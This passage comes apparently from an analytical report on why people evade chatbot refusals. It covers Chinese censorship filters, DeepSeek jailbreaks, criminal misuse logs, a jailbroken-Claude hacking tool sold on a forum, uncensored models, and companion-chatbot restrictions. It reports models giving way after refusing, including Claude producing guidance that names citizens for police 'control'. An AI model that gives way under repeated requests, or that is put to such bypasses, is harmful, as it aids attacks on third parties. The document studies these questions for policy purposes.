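Here N is the number of people, a the attempts per person, p the chance that an attempt succeeds (which rises with skill), and h the harm per success. The formula overstates the harm when the same person succeeds repeatedly, because someone who already has a working answer gains little by getting it again. For some political requests, h is zero or negative. For example, a factory worker who finds out whether compulsory overtime is legal benefits and endangers nobody.

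### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Chinese chatbots are the closest case to state censorship because the government sets the rules and punishes companies that break them. Ablove and colleagues describe regulations that require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and avoid content that may harm national security. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two chatbot sites to shut down for failing to meet legal requirements. A company that lets a forbidden answer through could lose its business, so it has a strong reason to add filters to a model it has already trained to refuse.

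The researchers put 80 sensitive questions to five services, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese. Baidu-Chat blocked the most and Doubao the fewest, as described earlier. Of the 240 versions, Kimi blocked 117 at least once, DeepSeek 88 and Qwen 62. Experts on Chinese censorship chose the questions to provoke blocks, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary user encounters one.

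Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat sometimes refused to answer only after they had searched the web and sent the links to the user's computer. The sites that the five services linked to most often included seven that the Great Firewall blocks, such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. The rules also varied with language. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory when the researchers asked in English but usually answered when they asked in Chinese.

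These filters run on the companies' own servers, so downloadable versions of the models don't include them. The refusals that come from training remain. Yadav and colleagues give an example in which Qwen 2.5, a downloadable model, declined a question that is sensitive in China but answered one that is sensitive in France.

### What users did with DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the app soon topped the American download charts. Within days, people were posting screenshots on Reddit and X in which the chatbot criticised the Chinese government. Laptop Mag's *DeepSeek jailbreakers are tricking the chatbot into bad-mouthing the Chinese government* describes the posts and the reporter's own attempts. The reporter could not get DeepSeek to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown or the treatment of the Uyghurs, but did get what looked like a recipe for an illegal drug. The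 political refusals held up better than a dangerous one in this case, though one person's afternoon of testing proves little.

Much of this activity was probably for show. Someone posting in English on Reddit can read about Tiananmen in an encyclopedia. People posted the screenshots because others would enjoy them, and some came from a jailbreaker who already had a following. This kind of effort should fade once the joke is old, but nobody seems to have counted the posts, let alone the private attempts, so we can't tell how quickly it faded.

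Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* provides better evidence of real need. Gazzetta, a group that studies how to get useful information to people, tested DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini with five situations that Chinese workers face. These included compulsory overtime at a technology company, a protest by delivery drivers, and the 2018 arrest of workers who had tried to form a union at Jasic, a company in Shenzhen. Independent unions are illegal in China, so a worker with a grievance has few safe people to ask.

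DeepSeek refused direct questions about strikes and independent unions, sometimes after it had begun to answer. When the testers persisted, it gave detailed advice on how to find allies among colleagues, agree on demands and prepare for retaliation. It also gave the addresses and phone numbers of labour offices in Hangzhou without being asked.

ChatGPT and Gemini discussed the same subjects freely but less usefully. ChatGPT recommended two organisations, but one had shut down years earlier and the other operated from abroad. Gemini kept telling workers to consult a labour lawyer, which most of them have little chance of doing.

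So political refusals can keep people from something they badly need, and a foreign chatbot isn't always a good replacement. But the testers were researchers with time to spare, and Gazzetta concludes that most workers could not do what they did. The test shows that V in the earlier rule can be high, but not that workers try to get around the refusals.

They may also have reason to be afraid. Chinese chatbots commonly require a mobile number, which in mainland China is tied to the owner's identity card. Gazzetta warns that the record of someone's attempts could mark them for surveillance, though it doesn't report a case of this. If many people share this worry, the users with the strongest political need may make very few attempts.

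Outside China, people who disliked DeepSeek's political refusals could soon switch to a version without them, which was easier than evading them. The model was free to download, so other companies could run it without DeepSeek's filters or retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to discuss the subjects the original avoided. There is no count of how many people switched to it, and it was of little use to a worker in Guangdong who did not know it existed or could not reach it.

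### Western models and politics

Western models also refuse some political requests. In the Oversight Board's test, they refused more often to criticise the authorities of countries that restrict speech. Dai and colleagues found that two OpenAI models suddenly became stricter on particular subjects in 2025. The two studies used different models and very different requests, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. No study seems to have put the same political requests to the main Western models throughout 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether these models have become more or less willing to answer overall.

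Yadav and colleagues tested seven models, most of them Western, on 3,600 political prompts. They based half on tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold, and half on questions considered sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. Most of the models refused some political subjects even when the prompt only named them. When the researchers tried a published bypass technique, some models refused more often. A user who copies an elaborate trick may therefore do worse than one who asks plainly, as happened with old jailbreak templates in late 2023.

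No public data show sustained evasion of Western models' political refusals. This may be because nobody has looked, but there is good reason to expect little evasion. Someone who wants a flyer against a king can write one in ten minutes or ask another chatbot. The refused text is rarely worth much more than these alternatives, so V is small.

In the published cases, the people who have gone to the most trouble over political requests work for governments or their contractors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so the users connected through VPNs. One group asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks. But it wrote many of the group's other comments, which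 posed as the views of ordinary Americans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had also refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

Claude did not hold to every refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user with links to a Chinese police academy who asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for stories based on anonymous sources.

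This reverses the usual roles in circumvention research, where a state imposes a block and citizens get around it. Here officials used VPNs and repeated requests to get past a foreign company's rules so that they could act against citizens. Few people would defend these requests, so the refusals were political but not contested in the sense used here. It would make little sense to count the propagandist and the factory worker together as "political" users.

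### Who asks for dangerous help?

The people who try to get dangerous help from a chatbot include criminals, scientists, people who are just curious, and professional testers, such as the government experts who took hours to break the best safeguards. The curious are harder to count because the British survey didn't ask which subjects people used to explore a chatbot's limits. The Laptop Mag reporter presumably meant no harm.

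The most detailed evidence comes from criminals' own logs. Chatbots and coding assistants often save what the user types, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected many of these logs from malicious users. According to Talos's *Keep going bro, you've got this*, most of these users got the models to comply, and none needed a technically sophisticated method.

One user was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The user seemed to know little about programming but already controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model eventually began to object repeatedly, but by then it had supplied the basic tool. In another case, the user gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which did the job without objecting.

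These logs are evidence against the idea that offenders usually avoid guarded models. They don't show how many offenders succeed, because Talos gives no totals and found only people who had left their logs where researchers could get them. Someone who gave up when their first request was refused would have left little worth analysing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is more reassuring. It reports that OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the hackers the company caught mostly asked for help that looked harmless. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was describing individual requests, while Talos looked at whether people ended up with working tools. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells its models and Cisco, which owns Talos, sells protection against attacks.

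If a request looks harmless, there may be no refusal to get past. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into websites on a large scale, with more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude to understand and debug the scanner's code and to decide which victims were most valuable. Check Point found no record of a jailbreak, so measuring danger by counting jailbreaks would have missed this operation.

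Anthropic's report shows both patterns in one case. An Iranian user who was developing malware and fake login pages spread the work over 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the purpose was harder to see.

A group in northern Yemen kept using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles despite many refusals. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

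Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical misuse. They cover December 2025 to August 2026. Only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. This may mean the stricter safeguards on those models worked, but Fable 5 had been available only since June, and an offender who could do the same thing with an older model had no reason to try Fable 5.

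### Stolen keys and bypasses for sale

Offenders also buy access to models. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer, and Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen keys. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using keys that belonged to other people. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen keys from an AI company went on to attack about thirty more AI companies in roughly four days. The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

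A stolen key leads to the same model, with the same safeguards, as a paid one, so this trade is not a way around refusals. The thief gets free computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. Resellers also serve people in countries where Anthropic does not do business, and the first obstacle for those customers is a block on access, much like the one a VPN user faces. A busy market in keys therefore shows that criminals want the models, but not that they find the refusals hard to overcome.

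Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a seller known as Trim, who appeared on a Russian-language forum at the end of March 2026 with a tutorial on getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. By 21 June, Trim was selling a hacking tool with the bypasses built in. Trim said the Claude key used for it had cost $4 from a reseller on Telegram.

Trim went from sharing a jailbreak to selling it in under three months, becoming a supplier like VPN makers. Buyers don't have to understand the bypass or repair it when Anthropic blocks it. There seem to be no figures on how many people bought the tool or how well it worked.

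Buyers also have to trust the seller, who may be dishonest. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude. The group instead passed its customers' requests to a different model, stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

### Using a model that doesn't refuse

An offender can also avoid refusals by using an uncensored model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many such models exist and who uses them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held about 700,000 by June 2024, far too many to test one by one. But publishers often state which older model they started from and what data they trained it on. The researchers used these statements to link 17,104 models and their training data in a network. They labelled 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, along with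 171 training datasets, and used software to infer the status of the rest from their connections.

This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, which suggests that fewer than about 4% of the labels are wrong.

The total still overstates how many different models were available. Three-quarters were compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper computers, which leaves at most about 2,950 distinct models. Download counts are misleading too, because many people will have downloaded the most popular model for ordinary work. That model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads and was a general-purpose model that its makers had released without safeguards.

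Lin and colleagues then looked at what publishers said their models were for. A model could have several functions.

| Advertised function | Number of models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual and other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult stories | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Hacking | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
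| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sex dominates here, as it does in the chat logs. Politics does not appear, although a general uncensored model may well answer political questions. If many people were looking for a way around political refusals, more publishers would probably advertise one.

The researchers also found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, ten help with hacking or malicious code, and eight adult stories, with some offering more than one. Two of the seven directories they searched listed only adult chatbots, which inflates the share of sexual services. They could identify the underlying models for only 65 of the 188 sites they suspected, so the true number of services is probably higher. The study also counts adult role-play as cybercrime, though much of it is not, so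 "used in cybercrime" covers more here than most readers would expect.

The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, and 32 of them concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers to set up their own models instead of paying for a commercial criminal chatbot. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who used their own brand name instead. Even so, the listings show no sign of criminals moving to uncensored models in large numbers.

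### How often do offenders switch?

Nobody has published the share of offenders who switch models when they meet a refusal. Individual cases suggest many use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a different model on a private network. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down.

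The clearest example of switching comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading the immune system. The requests led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not operate.

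The platform's developer had noticed that refusals annoyed these customers, and built software that sent the prompts Claude would refuse to another company's model. The scientists switched models without any effort, because the platform did it for them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Another researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks about work with bird flu, including plans to adapt the virus to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this person from using its stronger models for the work, so all of it was done with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that those two models gave limited help, mostly with routine analysis and study design. In this case, a refusal reduced the danger even though the user kept working with Anthropic's models.

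Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the closest the report comes to a count, and it covers only people who were still using Claude, because a company can't see offenders who went straight to an uncensored model and stayed there.

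### Politics and danger on the four measures

More people probably try to get past political refusals than dangerous ones, because far more people ask about politics than about malware or viruses. This is a guess, since there is no count of people who try to get past either kind of refusal, in China or anywhere else. Both groups are likely much smaller than the group trying to get past refusals to write sexual stories.

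**Attempts per person.** The most persistent users on record wanted dangerous help. They sent thousands of messages, opened new accounts after a ban and came back after a failed rocket test. But the record may underrepresent persistent political users, because AI companies look for and report on dangerous users, while nobody publishes reports on, for example, a worker who spent three evenings asking about strikes. Commercial motives can produce even more persistence. One AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract it.

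The most skilled people work on refusals of dangerous requests, partly because these have the best safeguards and partly because companies and governments pay experts to test them. But most of the criminals in Talos's logs got past the models with no more technical skill than Gazzetta's testers needed with DeepSeek. Expertise mattered more afterwards, when experienced hackers turned the models' help into effective attacks, while beginners got tools they could barely operate or repair.

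Dangerous requests do far more harm than political ones when they succeed. Talos and Check Point describe working attacks, and in one of Anthropic's cases a gang that used AI in its break-ins got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A successful political request usually produces a poem, a flyer or a history lesson. The exceptions are requests from people with power over others. In one case, it took only one more prompt to get a list of ten citizens for the police to control, which can seriously harm those ten people.

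### Do other sources explain the lack of political effort?

One explanation for the weak evidence that people evade political refusals is that they don't need to. If one chatbot won't criticise a president, another will, and so will a newspaper. This fits the earlier prediction that good substitutes reduce evasion. It also fits the case of DeepSeek, whose political refusals foreigners could easily avoid by using something else. People seeking dangerous help lack a good substitute if no unguarded model can match the guarded one.

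The explanation assumes that a refused user can get an answer elsewhere, and a state can prevent that. By 2024, China had approved 188 providers of language models, which had more than 600 million users in total and all had to follow the same law. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve the country, and the firewall blocks many of the websites that would answer the same questions. Someone refused by one approved chatbot can try another, but may be refused again for the same reason.

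Control is less complete than this suggests. Doubao blocked far less than Baidu-Chat in Ablove and colleagues' test, so switching services could still help with many subjects. A person with a good enough computer can also run a downloaded model without the services' filters. These gaps matter less for the subjects the state cares about most. Four of the five services consistently blocked the question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 before the model could answer.

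Even where a state closes every alternative, most people may not try to get around the censorship. The Beijing students with free access to uncensored news mostly ignored it until someone gave them a reason to read it. Removing the substitutes raises V only for people who already want the answer, so political refusals should draw the most effort from people in a closed system who need the information for their own lives, such as a worker about to confront an employer. The Chinese companies could check this against their logs, but no such figures are public.

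## What happens when a chatbot withdraws something people were used to?

After China blocked Instagram in 2014, about half of its active users there kept posting, and the VPNs they used also gave them access to the rest of the blocked internet. If chatbot users behave similarly, suddenly withdrawing a popular feature would likely lead some of them to learn ways around the restrictions, and those methods would likely give them access to other forbidden material too. The best tests so far come from two companion chatbot services and from a feature that OpenAI promised and has not released. All three concern sex and romance, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to losing something like programming help.

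### Replika removes erotic roleplay

The Replika app gives each user an AI companion. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with theirs, and subscribers could use it for erotic roleplay. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

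*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, partly because people posted more overall. Total posts rose from roughly 93 a day to 374, and positive posts from 24 to 60. But the negative share also grew by about 11 percentage points. That share fell slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change. Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

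The complaints worked for some users. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, switch back to the old version. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the next day that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched.

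That number is surprisingly small after such an outcry, but it was an early count. Many eligible users may not have heard the news yet, and some had probably stopped using the app. If Replika had 2.5 million active users, as De Freitas and colleagues report, the 3,784 people who posted on Reddit were only about 0.15% of them. Their posts are good evidence that the change badly hurt some people, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many.

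There is no count of how many users tried to get round the new filter. I expect fewer did than after the Instagram block, because evading the filter couldn't restore what people had lost. A VPN brought back the same Instagram, with the same friends and photographs, but a Replika user who tricked the new version into a sexual reply still had a companion whose personality seemed to have changed. Even users of the free version, which had never included erotic roleplay, complained about the change in personality.

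A rival app could not easily replace a companion either. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users from Replika's Reddit communities and found that they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. Two of the four communities they recruited from were r/replika_uncensored and r/replikarefuge. The names suggest that some users had gathered to recover the old behaviour or find somewhere else to go, but they don't show how many succeeded.

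### Character.AI's filters and the move to other services

Character.AI tightened its filters over several years, so researchers have no single date on which to look for a jump in evasion. Some users traded workarounds on Reddit. Kieserman and colleagues warn that if the company restricts its characters much further, users may turn to less regulated platforms.

Some users of AI companions were already switching services. In *Technically Love*, which covers Reddit posts about AI romance from 2017 to August 2025, posts about platform rules commonly asked for or offered recommendations for other services, usually because they allowed more erotic content. Several posters had left a platform after failing to get an explanation from its staff, but they had not given up on AI companions.

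The odds that a post would concern the rules rose by 36% a year, enough to take such posts from a fifth of the total to about a quarter in one year. Over the same period, the odds that a post would mainly describe a loving relationship fell by 30% a year. Tighter rules are one possible reason. Another is that people with nothing to complain about lost interest in posting once AI romance was no longer new.

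The study has no separate count of recommendations, and it can't track people from one service to another, because 91% of the writers posted only once. Most of the posts also came from communities devoted to Replika or Character.AI, where people who have moved on have little reason to write. Fabes has no separate count of moves between services either. About 17% of the 5,504 posts in that study were mainly about "continuity", a category that combines such moves with complaints about lost memories and altered personalities.

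Complaint and exit are both well documented for companion chatbots, and evasion less so. Exit may be more common than evasion because users only have to move to a permissive service once, but have to get past a filter every time it interrupts a scene.

### Character.AI bars under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day, then gradually less. Fortune (2025) reports that the company promised teenagers other things to do, such as making videos and stories with characters, and cited questions from regulators as one reason for the change. Families of teenagers who had died by suicide or suffered mental health crises had also sued the company.

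Unlike Replika's users, these teenagers had nearly four weeks' notice and the promise of a replacement. Both should reduce evasion, according to the research on website blocks. But the replacement left out open-ended conversation, which was the main reason to use the service. Companion users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on these chatbots, felt that age restrictions had removed something that helped them cope. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Some supported limits on sexual content for minors but objected to a sudden, complete ban.

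A teenager who wants to stay on Character.AI has to get past an age check, which takes no skill with prompts. The company said it would identify minors with its own software and outside services. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports early doubts about the plan. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, states that weak enforcement makes it easy to sign up with a false age and that young people still get in. The study calls its evidence for this anecdotal. Part of that evidence is young people sharing characters and conversations on TikTok, which doesn't show how many of them had an account after the ban.

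Lying about one's age resembles using a VPN more closely than most jailbreaks do. A teenager who lies to keep talking to a favourite character gets an adult account and everything else adults are allowed. This is a gateway effect in the original sense, and the teenager need not have been interested in the other material at the start. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### The adult mode that never arrived

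In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to release this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to early 2026. In March 2026 it delayed the release again, telling Axios that other work mattered to more users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". Later that month, OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely.

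The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the reasons for the decision. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, some employees thought the feature had little to do with OpenAI's mission, and investors expected a small profit for a large risk to the company's reputation. The software that estimated users' ages was also wrong about one time in ten. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

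OpenAI's plan for an adult content option in ChatGPT was still on hold in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had no launch date but that OpenAI had not cancelled it. ChatGPT could discuss sexual health and relationships but could still refuse explicit requests.

This episode is a weak test of the prediction about withdrawal because users never had the feature. They could be disappointed, but they had no habit or familiar companion to lose. An increase in jailbreaks after March 2026 would suggest that a broken promise is enough to make people start evading restrictions, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether this happened. Launching the feature would have been a more useful test, because if many people jailbreak ChatGPT only to write explicit fiction, attempts by verified adults should have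 dropped within days.

### From a love scene to a weapon

For a withdrawn romance feature to make dangerous misuse more common, several things have to happen in turn. Some users must learn a method general enough to work outside fiction. The method must then get past the safeguards on a dangerous subject. Finally, some of these users must want dangerous help that they would not otherwise have obtained. The number of extra people who get such help is roughly

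N × g × t × d

where N is the number of new evaders, g the share who learn a general method, t the chance that it works on the dangerous subject, and d the share who would go on to use it there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a withdrawal leads a million people to evade the restriction, 5% of them learn a general method for bypassing safeguards, and one in a thousand of those would use it for something dangerous. If the same safeguard covers both fiction and weapons, the method might work on weapons requests half the time, and 25 extra people would get an answer. If a separate classifier covers weapons and stops the method 98% of the time, the number falls to one, and the company doesn't have to block love scenes to achieve this.

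There is little evidence on g. Most people who get past a refusal seem to reword the request or send it again, and neither gives them a technique they could use on another subject. In the WildChat logs, most uses of copied templates involved templates with openly erotic names. Some of these might have worked on other subjects, but the published figures do not show whether anyone tried.

In early 2023, the best jailbreak template in Shen and colleagues' tests worked on nearly every restricted subject, so success on one subject strongly predicted success on another. The link is weaker for models with stronger safeguards on particular subjects, such as the one FAR.AI found far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse. Someone who had succeeded on that model's easier subjects would have learned very little about their chances on biology.

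The link has not disappeared everywhere. In FAR.AI's later test of Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every subject area cost only $34 more to develop than one that worked only on cyberattacks. None of these tests began with the methods ordinary people use for fiction, which would be the most direct way to measure the link.

OpenAI's work on adult mode suggests that spillover can also happen inside a model. The company had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make them produce explicit material reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which proved difficult to filter out. The training may have weakened the models' refusals more broadly, or the data may have contained such scenes. Either way, the unwanted material was closely related to what the engineers were trying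 to allow, so it isn't evidence that training a model to write love scenes makes it more willing to explain how to make a weapon.

### Do people move on to dangerous requests?

I found no study that follows chatbot users from mild jailbreaks to dangerous ones. The Instagram evidence sometimes used in its place shows people who came for photographs going on to read about politics and history. Many people are curious about those subjects once they can reach them, but far fewer want to make a weapon, so d should be much smaller than the equivalent share among Instagram's users.

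The closest thing to escalation in the companion research is users testing their chatbots. *Technically Love* describes users who provoked their chatbots to find their limits, often after the chatbots had behaved erratically. It also describes a few who acted out violence against their chatbots, one apparently out of boredom. These users had moved on to harsher fiction, which is very different from seeking real instructions for causing harm.

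A company could look for escalation in its own records. It would check whether accounts that first got past a refusal in the weeks after it removed a feature later triggered the classifiers for dangerous subjects more often than similar accounts that had never used the feature. The comparison group matters because some people enjoy testing every limit they meet, and they would appear in both the mild and the dangerous records even if mild jailbreaks did not lead to dangerous ones.

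### Would allowing more shrink the pool of evaders?

If most evaders want explicit fiction, a company that allowed it for adults could leave most of them with no reason to evade. Most of the refused story prompts in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* were explicit, so refusals could also fall sharply.

The effect on harm would be less direct. In the invented example used earlier, 200,000 people tried to get past the refusal of a love scene and 200 tried to get help with a weapon. If allowing such scenes removed nine-tenths of the first group, the second group's share of all evaders would rise from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Investigators would read far fewer harmless cases for each dangerous one. But the same 200 people would still be trying, and the same ten would succeed unless the company used the time saved to stop them.

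Allowing the fiction users want could also reduce the supply of jailbreak templates, because fewer people would write, test and repair them for fun. But a general template might keep working longer if only a few dangerous users needed it than if thousands of story writers were using it.

Replika accidentally created a good test of whether permission reduces evasion. It let people who joined in late January 2023 have erotic roleplay back, but not people who joined a few days later. The two groups were presumably much alike, so if permission does reduce evasion, the later group should have made more attempts to get past the filter, or left sooner. Replika could have compared them, but no such comparison seems to be public.

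### Objections to allowing more

Allowing something may increase demand for it. The students in Beijing valued foreign news more after they had read some, and people may likewise want more explicit or more extreme stories once a chatbot writes them readily. This would matter little if the stories were harmless, but OpenAI's advisers were worried about users' attachment to the chatbot itself. The Replika surveys partly support that concern. In a separate survey of 120 users, people expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite car, app or game character, though less than a pet. A company that encourages such attachments and later reverses its policy may cause more distress than one that never allowed them.

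Keeping children out is the harder problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have had access to adult mode. OpenAI could set the check to treat doubtful cases as children, but then more adults would face refusals meant for teenagers and have a new reason to evade them. Adults who don't want to prove their age might also leave, as many visitors to pornographic sites did.

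OpenAI has since tried to separate teenagers from adults more clearly. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version that OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026 to every user it identifies as under 18. In this version, the chatbot avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested it in October and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A separate teenage version makes permission for adults easier to defend only if it works and teenagers actually end up using it.

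Some requests, including those for sexual material about children, would also stay forbidden under any rule. Allowing other explicit content therefore moves the boundary, and some people will still try to cross it. They should be a smaller group with less public sympathy. But OpenAI's engineers could not filter out scenes of incest, which suggests that the new boundary might be harder to enforce than a ban on all explicit content.

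### The case for separate safeguards

These objections are about sex, attachment and children, so they are not reasons to use one safeguard for both love scenes and weapons. If dangerous subjects have their own classifiers, a company can relax its rules on fiction, or tighten them after a scandal, with much less effect on the protection against serious harm.

Separate classifiers can block harmless questions, as Fable 5's early biology classifier did, which gives a new group of users a reason to look for a way around them. They also cover only the subjects their makers thought of. They don't help someone who is becoming dependent on a companion chatbot, because each message in the conversation may be about something permitted.

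A chatbot's classifiers no longer apply once a user leaves for another model. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to write explicit stories has a model that will also attempt dangerous requests, with no classifier to block them. The remaining protection for the public is that the model may be too weak to give useful help. The best security argument for permitting adult fiction is that it gives people who only want a story less reason to acquire such a model. The benefit depends on how many of them would ever have used it for anything else, and that number looks small on the present evidence.

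## Do people evade more when they think a refusal is unjustified?

When Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning, its users lost something they valued. Either the loss or the lack of warning could explain their anger. If the loss itself pushes people to evade a restriction, a company can do little except restore the feature. But if people mind more about how the company treats them, clearer, politer or more consistent refusals should lead to fewer jailbreaks under the same rule.

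### Two theories of resistance

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey rules mainly when they see the authority behind them as legitimate. They judge legitimacy largely by procedural justice, which is how fairly the authority makes and applies its rules. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) lists four things people look for: a chance to give their side (voice), rules that apply to everyone alike and come with reasons (neutrality), courtesy (respect), and signs that the authority means well (trust). People who get these accept decisions against them more readily.

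Much of the evidence comes from courts and the police, and Katsaros and colleagues warn that a private company may not have the same standing as a state. They also expect the effect to depend on whether people feel they share a community with the authority. Few users may feel that way about the company behind a chatbot.

According to reactance theory, which goes back to the psychologist Jack Brehm in the 1960s, people who feel that someone has taken away or threatened a freedom want it back. *Digital Resilience in Social Media Feminist Activism* (Zhang and Quan-Haase, 2026) uses a version of the theory in which reactance is a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts about the restriction. People can recover the freedom directly, by doing the forbidden thing, or indirectly, by doing something else that implies they are still free.

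Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a love scene, but it explains why, refuses everyone who asks for the same thing, and offers an appeal. Tyler's theory predicts less evasion than after a curt or erratic refusal. Reactance theory predicts little change, because the user still has no love scene, and an explanation that reads like a lecture might increase evasion. Under reactance theory, the appeal would help only if it succeeded, because success would restore the user's freedom. The theories also disagree about an unfair refusal of something the user never expected to get. Tyler would expect it to weaken respect for the company's rules, while reactance theory would predict no reactance, because the user hasn't lost a freedom they thought they had.

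In the earlier rule for when people evade a block, a sense of legitimacy adds to moral reluctance, M. Reactance needs a new term, R, for the satisfaction of defying the restriction:

p × V + R > E + F + M

Subtracting R from both sides leaves M − R on the right, so reducing reluctance by a minute has the same effect as increasing defiance by a minute. In the invented example of the love scene, either change would double the number of people who try, from 200,000 to 400,000. For the weapon, the number would rise only from 200 to 220. So under both theories, feelings about a rule should matter most where evasion takes little effort.

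We can't tell which theory is right from the number of attempts, but we might be able to from who makes them. Thinking a rule is illegitimate gives people who don't want the content no reason to evade it, unless they value defiance itself. About half of the British jailbreakers in Grosse and Ebert's survey were not after the refused information. This doesn't clearly support reactance, because they mostly wanted to have fun or explore the chatbot's limits, and neither requires resentment.

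### What evaders say about the rules

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) is based on the interviews, mentioned earlier, with 19 TikTok creators who disguised sensitive words. Most had already received at least one formal violation from TikTok, and some had lost videos or been temporarily unable to post. The creators said all the penalties were for harmless material. For example, a queer creator who used a reclaimed slur kept losing videos for hate speech, and a sex educator used an emoji to avoid a penalty for nudity.

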